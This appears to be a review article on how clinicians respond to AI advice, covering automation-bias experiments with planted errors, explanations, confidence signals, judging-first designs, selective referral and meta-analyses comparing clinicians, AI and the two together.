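| Drug | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | High sensitivity | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Effective | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47 | 0 |

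In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low sensitivity" patients. To detect the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. The error also led to fewer recoveries, because the average physician left 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and six or seven more of those 13 would have recovered with the drug.

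The second experiment did not have this trap, because treatment had no effect. The average physician treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group would have recovered. This gave physicians a small but reasonable comparison, yet they rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47 out of 100.

The AI's labels did not cause all of that. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and Vinas and colleagues had no group of physicians who saw patients without labels. The labels do explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings. The setting also encouraged the physicians to defer to the AI, since they were recruited through an online survey platform and knew nothing about the disease or how the AI worked. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an expert-looking label is a sensible way to start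 in that position. The final ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians gave them after seeing 60 patients.

### Trained doctors and a flawed chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong advice from a chatbot would mislead doctors trained to use AI. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

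The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. In addition to the final diagnosis, physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps, according to the university's earlier plan for the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

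Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed group also named the best diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Its averages include three cases with sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read them. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

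The trial can't show that the flawed chatbot left physicians worse off than having no chatbot, because every physician had access to one. It also can't show that the training failed, because every physician had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30.

The same group's earlier trial gives some idea of how the physicians would have scored without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed the study, and those with a chatbot scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. If sound advice raised scores by as much in the second trial as in the first, even the physicians half of whose advice was flawed did better than they would have without AI, but that is a big assumption. Physicians with an unaltered chatbot scored 13 points higher in the second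 trial than in the first, so the two trials clearly differed in their cases, their physicians or how the physicians used the chatbot.

### Would any wrong advice do this?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any misinformation would have this effect. If so, "automation bias" is the wrong name for it, because the same errors from a textbook or a colleague would have misled the physicians just as much. Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out, because their trial had no third group that received the same errors from a human source.

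*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had reported roughly that comparison with chest X-rays. The study gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight cases each, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The supposed source did not significantly affect either group's accuracy.

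The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they didn't act on that opinion. People's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its mistakes. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI also had no significant effect on how often they treated patients. In an earlier experiment, members of the public had also been misled by worthless patient labels that nobody had attributed to an AI.

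So the objection is probably right about the cause, but "any misinformation" is too strong as a general rule, because doctors easily reject some wrong advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart, and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose drug and fluid doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw an AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous, such as a steep increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high.

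The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. The nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to talk some of them out of their decision and succeeded only 5% of the time. Like half of Schlicker's participants, these physicians had made their own judgment first, but they were working on a familiar problem, the errors were extreme, and they knew nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients.

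The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152, compared with about 63 of the 76 dangerous ones. Roughly two in five of their interventions were therefore against a dose that the researchers considered safe. Disagreeing with a safe dose does less harm than accepting a dangerous one, and doctors can reasonably differ over sepsis doses. Still, doctors who catch many errors may do so partly because they are inclined to reject recommendations in general.

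Doctors were reviewing other people's suggestions long before AI. General practitioners, for example, commonly propose a diagnosis when they refer a patient (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*). But if doctors are no better at catching an AI's errors than a colleague's, that is little comfort to anyone relying on their review. An AI's errors are also worse in one respect, because a faulty system can give the same wrong suggestion to everyone who uses it, while a colleague's mistaken hunch reaches only a few doctors.

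### Mistakes the doctor would have made anyway

When a doctor and an AI give the same wrong diagnosis, the AI may have misled the doctor, or the case may have been difficult for both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish these two explanations.

Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a chatbot. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, which the doctor could see in 140 of the 260 consultations but not in the other 120. The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations because the cases were hard, not because anyone had planted errors.

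Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they couldn't. Without this comparison, researchers might have attributed the whole 57% to over-reliance, although doctors would have made many of those errors unaided. After adjustment, seeing the suggestion raised the match rate by 17 percentage points. With so few consultations, the plausible range ran from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase, so the experiment can't rule out either a serious problem or no problem.

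The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with it, compared with 62% without it. An exploratory analysis found the largest gains in the hardest quarter of cases and a loss of about eight percentage points in the easiest quarter, where doctors had little to gain from advice. Doctors working without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably inflated its measured benefit. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

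### What planted errors can establish

These experiments expose clinicians to far more wrong advice than many deployed tools would give them.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of the main set | Right advice |
| Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | 47% | The same readers unaided |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 10%, rising to 100% | Unaided first judgements |
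| Qazi and colleagues | 50% in one group | Error-free advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | Right advice |
| Festor and colleagues | 33% | Safe advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 38% | The same AI, hidden |

There is a practical reason for this. To show each radiologist 12 errors from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed 240 mammograms instead of 40. But it means that the average scores in these experiments say almost nothing about whether a real tool helps. That depends on a sum:

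change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice)

Suppose that right advice makes a doctor 10 percentage points more accurate and wrong advice makes her 30 points less accurate. With a tool that is wrong 40% of the time, she is on average 6 points less accurate than she would be alone. With one that is wrong 5% of the time, she is 8 points more accurate, even though each piece of wrong advice harms her accuracy just as much. The tool lowers her average accuracy only if it is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

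Planting errors is a good way to estimate the loss term, as long as researchers also measure unaided performance. It can also show which errors get through and which clinicians accept them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms on brain scans cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 readings, but the result fits a review of such research, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. The review found 13 studies that separated right advice from wrong. Wrong advice often lowered performance, and experts were less likely to follow it.

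It is less certain that a loss measured with frequent errors also applies to a tool that rarely makes them. Frequent errors might make doctors suspicious, in which case the experiments understate how much wrong advice doctors accept in a clinic. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long use of an accurate system may increase trust and erode skill. Skitka's flying students made mistakes when an aid that seldom failed did fail, so people are not immune to errors just because they are rare. However, *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* reports that medical residents accepted no more wrong suggestions after a run of right ones than without it. Those suggestions didn't come from an AI, though, and one session with written cases is a poor substitute for a year with a system that is nearly always right.

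*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the mammography experiments and the Pakistani trial and classes such evidence as a "signal", which can suggest hypotheses but is too weak to show how large or lasting the harm is. That is a fair judgement about the size of the harm. But the experiments do refute the claim that a qualified reviewer will reliably catch the AI's errors, because a few well-run counterexamples are enough to do so.

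A hospital can't use these experiments alone to predict how many errors will reach its patients, because that number also depends on how often its system is wrong. If reviewers let half of the system's errors through, 1,000 cases will include 25 uncorrected errors when the system is wrong 5% of the time and 200 when it is wrong 40% of the time. The hospital has to measure the system's error rate itself. The estimate of one half would also come from clinicians who knew their mistakes wouldn't harm patients, so it may not hold in practice.

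## Experiments on ways to improve checking

Reviewers miss many of an AI's errors, so researchers have looked for ways to help them catch more, such as explaining the AI's advice, warning doctors when it may be wrong, having them make their own decision before they see it, and training them. These methods can help doctors catch more errors and still lead to worse decisions, because doctors may also start rejecting more correct advice.

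### Less trust or better judgement

Suppose an AI gives a doctor a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 100 nodules, and 80 are right. She follows 60 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 70 correct decisions. The table shows what three hypothetical remedies might do.

| Remedy | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
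|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A warning that lowers her trust in all advice | 48 | 7 | 61 |
| An explanation that raises her trust in all advice | 72 | 13 | 79 |
| A signal that helps her tell right advice from wrong | 72 | 5 | 87 |

With the warning, she catches three more errors but rejects 12 more correct recommendations. With the explanation, she misses three more errors but makes nine more correct decisions, because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong. Only the signal raises her total above the 80 correct decisions she would make by accepting every recommendation.

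Researchers have to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately to tell whether explanations improve people's judgement or just make them more trusting. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so its positive result could mean either.

### Explanations

Explaining an AI's diagnosis should, in theory, improve doctors' judgement, because they can reject a diagnosis if they see that it rests on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary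 disease (a long-term lung condition).

The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, the map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

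The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. That 2.2-point difference between the biased models with and without heat maps could easily be chance. Plausible effects of the heat maps range from preventing more than half of the drop in accuracy to making it slightly worse. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

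When a clinician sees a bright patch over a bone on a heat map, she has to decide whether the model is faulty or has detected something she missed. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that heat maps and similar techniques don't let physicians verify a prediction.

Written explanations are easier to follow, which can make them more persuasive whether or not they are right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 members of the public judge whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

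When the AI was right, written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the bare answer. When it was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the bare answer. On average, accuracy was about three points higher with explanations than with the bare answer, because the AI was usually right. If those effects held for a less accurate AI, the bare answer would lead to higher accuracy when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

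Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. The AI's help raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points. Showing only the AI's answer produced the largest gain and adding written explanations the smallest, though that difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely reduced the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had very few correct answers to lose. Wrong advice might reduce their accuracy much more on a task they normally do well.

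The evidence for marking up medical images is more encouraging. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with both its prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Annotations probably help because the reader can check the marked spot for blood, but the AI can't mark a bleed it has missed.

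Readers in this experiment lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, partly because the advice was usually correct. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases and that correct, annotated advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with having no AI. The 84% figure combines the benefit of the annotations with the benefit of the advice, and it leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong.

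Other results with specialists are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, and the benefit did not depend on their experience. In an experiment described in a review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

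Explanations can also affect how people feel about a decision without improving it. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners explanations in four formats. The format affected how much the doctors trusted the AI and how long they took, but not their accuracy. Their accuracy averaged over 95% even with the less reliable AI, so there was little left to improve. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had far more room to improve, as they were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the answer of an AI with a reported accuracy of about 76%. Explanations then increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

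### Confidence signals and warnings

A simpler approach is to tell doctors how often the AI has been right, either across all its past cases or only in cases like the present one. For instance, the endocrinologist might learn that the AI had been right about seven in ten similar nodules.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Beyond Predictions*. Their 272 participants, US adults recruited online, did a task unrelated to medicine. They used facts such as age, education and type of work to guess whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, and learned after each guess whether they were right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40 people (80%).

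| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The overall accuracy figure made no significant difference. This makes sense, because a person who knows the AI is wrong a fifth of the time still doesn't know which answers are wrong. To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the relevant group. Seeing this figure helped, but no more than an ordinary confidence score did.

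Both signals could make participants more likely to follow a wrong answer. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the signals were suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, participants who also saw a low signal had about 40% to 45% lower odds of following the wrong answer. A high signal nearly doubled those odds when it was the figure for similar people and nearly tripled them when it was the confidence score.

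In this experiment, people who saw the figure for similar cases followed the AI's confident errors more often than people who saw no signal. They did so somewhat less often than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by much the same team, presents the experiment as a lesson for physicians and describes the figure as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident", which these results don't support. To produce this figure, a hospital would need to know how past cases turned out. A drug company would have very few cases with known outcomes, because it never tests most of the proteins that an AI ranks.

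The value of a confidence signal depends on how well it matches the AI's accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 adults answer 20 logic puzzles, see a simulated AI's answers labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then revise their own. The AI was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only two points where the labels were reversed.

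*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that combined a confidence signal with a general warning. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One of two randomly assigned groups also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

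The traffic light was based on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Physicians who saw these cues, an accuracy figure and a traffic light, scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is an average over all six cases, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from catching errors. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points, roughly half of the loss estimated from the group's earlier trial with planted errors. It is also unclear how much each cue contributed.

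The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from other AI systems. Planted errors are probably an easy test for it, because the rating models were not especially likely to make the same errors. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, similar models may well make it too, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, from the same model family that wrote the recommendations. The traffic light could then show orange or even green for a wrong recommendation, which might make doctors more likely to accept it.

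### Judging first

Cognitive forcing is meant to protect the doctor's own judgement. If she records a diagnosis before she sees the AI's, the AI can't influence what she looks for, and she can't overlook a disagreement between the two diagnoses.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge the photographs before or after seeing the AI's answer. Final accuracy was practically the same in both orders, for both the public and the doctors. But the order seemed to affect how much people deferred to the AI. Among doctors who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Among the public, it was about eight points higher, which could be due to chance.

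However, their measure of deference is crude, because it counts anyone who misjudged every photograph that the AI got wrong. Each person saw only two or three of these, so someone who ignored the AI but got them wrong because they were hard would also count as deferential. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians judge first, which is too strong when final accuracy didn't improve. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) summarises the version published in Nature Medicine more cautiously, saying that such designs "may" reduce over-reliance.

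People who record their own opinion first can still abandon it, because writing it down gives them no new evidence about who is right. Everyone in the logic-puzzle experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer roughly a third of the time if the AI's was labeled high confidence, and less than a sixth of the time if it was labeled low. Someone unsure of their own answer has some reason to defer to a confident adviser, and can't tell from the label that the adviser is wrong this time. Similarly, in the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first did worse than the others once the AI was wrong about everything.

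Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini warn in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians may also use AI too little because they anchor on their own first view, as the radiologists who read knee scans seem to have done. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice is unlikely to help these clinicians.

Whether or not recording a doctor's first opinion improves the decision, it lets the hospital determine later, once the truth about the case is known, whether the AI caused a mistake or the doctor would have made it anyway.

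### Training in AI literacy

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, the physicians in the Pakistani trials had learned what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. In the group's earliest trial, trained physicians with a chatbot did far better than trained physicians without one. But *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Despite their training, the physicians failed to benefit from much of its good advice.

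Physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after training. In the second trial, planted errors lowered trained physicians' scores. In the third, the traffic lights would have added little if training had already taught physicians to spot such errors. But none of the three trials included untrained physicians, so they can't show how much the courses helped.

Medical schools are starting to teach students about AI, but there is little evidence on how best to do it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is limited.

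Courses that concentrate on AI's mistakes could also teach people to trust it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether debugging an AI, or looking for its faults, would teach people when to rely on it. Across all groups, participants were right 64% of the time, although the AI advising them was right 80% of the time. They guessed that it was right less than 60% of the time and that they themselves did better with its advice. People who underestimate an AI in this way mainly need to learn how accurate it is.

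### Passing on only the uncertain cases

With selective referral, the AI handles the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes only the rest to a doctor, so the doctor no longer has to check every case. This saves doctors' time, and it can improve accuracy if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

The theoretical model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) predicts that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. The accompanying experiment includes an AI that is right 55% of the time but almost always more confident when it is right. Suppose a person who is also right 55% of the time accepts the AI's confident answers and decides the other cases herself. If she is still right 55% of the time on the cases the AI gets wrong, she will be right about 80% of the time overall. If she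 instead copied the more accurate AI in the same experiment, she would be right only 66% of the time.

Setting the threshold requires a record of how often the AI is right, and how often the doctor is right, at each level of confidence. In the invented example below, an AI assesses 1,000 nodules and gets 100 wrong, while the doctor assesses 80% of the nodules in every row correctly.

| AI's confidence | Nodules | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if the doctor decides |
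|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 35 | 40 |
| Above 90% | 700 | 25 | 140 |

The best threshold here is 70%. The doctor decides 100 cases, and total errors fall from 100 to 80. With a threshold of 90%, she would have three times as much work and there would be 85 errors, because the AI is slightly better than she is in the middle row. The general rule is to refer a case when the doctor is more likely than the AI to be right about cases with that score. A hospital might reasonably refer more cases if it worried about missed cancers, or fewer if doctors were scarce.

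The benefit disappears if doctors find the same cases hard. If the doctor were right about only 60% of the nodules in the first row, she would make 40 errors there, just as the AI does. Xu and colleagues' photographs give some reason for optimism, because the AI tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle and people did better when an image had atypical or unexpected features. Referral can use that difference only if the AI's confidence drops on unusual images.

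The doctor never sees the AI's confident errors. With the threshold at 70%, 60 of the AI's errors go through without review, and 25 of those would go through even at 90%. If a software update made the AI wrongly confident about more cases, it would refer fewer cases to the doctor, and the hospital might mistake the lighter workload for an improvement.

A hospital can guard against this by checking a random sample of the cases that the AI keeps. Of 50 nodules from the last row, the AI would normally be wrong about two, so ten errors would be a clear sign of a problem. But a doctor who is right 80% of the time would be wrong about ten of the 50, and most of her disagreements with the AI would come from her own mistakes. The hospital would need biopsies or long-term follow-up to count the AI's errors.

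## Experiments comparing clinicians, AI and the two together

A study that only compares people who have AI with people who don't can easily miss that the people are making the AI's answers worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. Two of them came out like this:

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
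|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |

With the last column included, bird identification looks like the bigger success. People identifying birds with the AI's help were 17 points more accurate than the AI alone, while people judging hotel reviews with its help were four points less accurate than the AI alone. This was despite the AI's help raising people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and only nine on the birds.

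*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, and that contests between AI and physicians encourage the misleading idea of replacing doctors. Testing the AI alone is still useful, even in a hospital that would never let it decide, because it shows how much of the AI's accuracy the doctors are failing to use. The test is also easy to add, since the AI can work through the same cases without any extra participants.

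### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. To combine scores in different units, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations. Across 370 effects, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse by 0.23 than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

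The second average combines two opposite results. The pair beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were the more accurate of the two. Where the AI was more accurate, the pair beat the people by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54. If we treat those last two figures as distances on one scale, which is only roughly right, the AI's advice closed a little under 60% of the gap between people's accuracy and the AI's.

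The seven medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyzed showed the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They may be right, but a more accurate AI is also harder to improve on because it leaves fewer errors to correct.

Comparing the pair with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the pair. Suppose a person, an AI and the pair would all score 80% in the long run. In a small experiment, chance will push some scores up and others down, and the higher of the two solo scores will usually be above 80%. The pair then appears to do worse when it is equally good. This effect is largest when the person and the AI have similar scores, so it probably explains little of the pair's shortfall where the AI was far ahead.

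The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. The pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. It did better by 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though that difference could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start, too few to show whether that works better.

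*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the 74 papers behind these results and attributes them to experimental designs that gave too little attention to human learning. A doctor who uses the same tool for a year might well learn where it fails, which she could not do in a one-hour experiment. But she would need informative feedback and have to interpret it correctly. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments received immediate feedback and still believed worthless labels.

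Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of these experiments predate the strongest language models and many used simple classifiers, so the results may not carry over to newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

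Only 171 of the 1,955 effects included a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on 54 experiments. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The loss may have grown since the first analysis because AI has become stronger, but the plausible ranges overlap too much to tell. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it necessarily lags behind current models.

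In the update, pairs tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. People also improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained its answers, though this may reflect greater trust in the AI rather than better judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas to test, because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

Liu and colleagues combined 52 health care studies. Qian (2026) summarises their findings in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*: AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This is some evidence against making doctors commit to an answer before they see the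 AI's, although a sequential hand-off can take other forms.

### Physicians with GPT-4

In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, run at the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

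As in Qazi and colleagues' first trial with planted errors, physicians earned points for their reasoning and proposed next steps as well as for the final diagnosis, which was worth only two points, so these scores are not the share of correct diagnoses. This scoring rewards complete answers, which favors a chatbot that writes quickly over a physician with ten minutes per case. The physicians with GPT-4 did somewhat better on the final diagnosis than those without it, though this too could be chance.

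The "GPT-4 alone" results also depended on the researchers, who refined a prompt over several attempts, pasted in each full case and ran it three times. The physicians had no such prompt, and 14 of the 50 had used a chatbot at most once. Many of those with access to GPT-4 may not have seen answers as good as the ones the researchers got. The 16-point gap therefore doesn't measure how often physicians saw correct answers and rejected them.

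The same group's next trial had a different result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what they would do next in five cases with no single right answer. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The scoring guides gave credit for every reasonable answer that a panel could think of, so the low percentages don't mean poor care.

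The physicians with GPT-4 evidently kept most of its advantage this time, but the trial is a weak test of what they added. The researchers had only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone, and the true difference between it and the physicians who used it could plausibly be seven or more points in either direction. The scoring also did not deduct points for wrong answers, so a physician who deleted a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4's plan would have gained no points, although that is the main thing a hospital wants from a reviewer.

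The large gap in the diagnostic trial led some of the same researchers to redesign how physicians and AI work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians worked on the same six cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first. In both arrangements, the system could then summarise where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis, and the physician could question it.

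| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The physicians using AI now scored two to five points below the AI alone, compared with 16 in the first trial, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, since physicians without AI and AI without physicians both scored about the same as in the first trial. The design is probably part of the explanation, but the physicians in the new trial were also more used to chatbots, and the system gave each of them a full analysis of the case, so they didn't depend on asking good questions.

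Seeing the AI's answer could also do harm. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher on these parts than those who answered first. This is further evidence against cognitive forcing, at least when the AI is this much better than unaided physicians.

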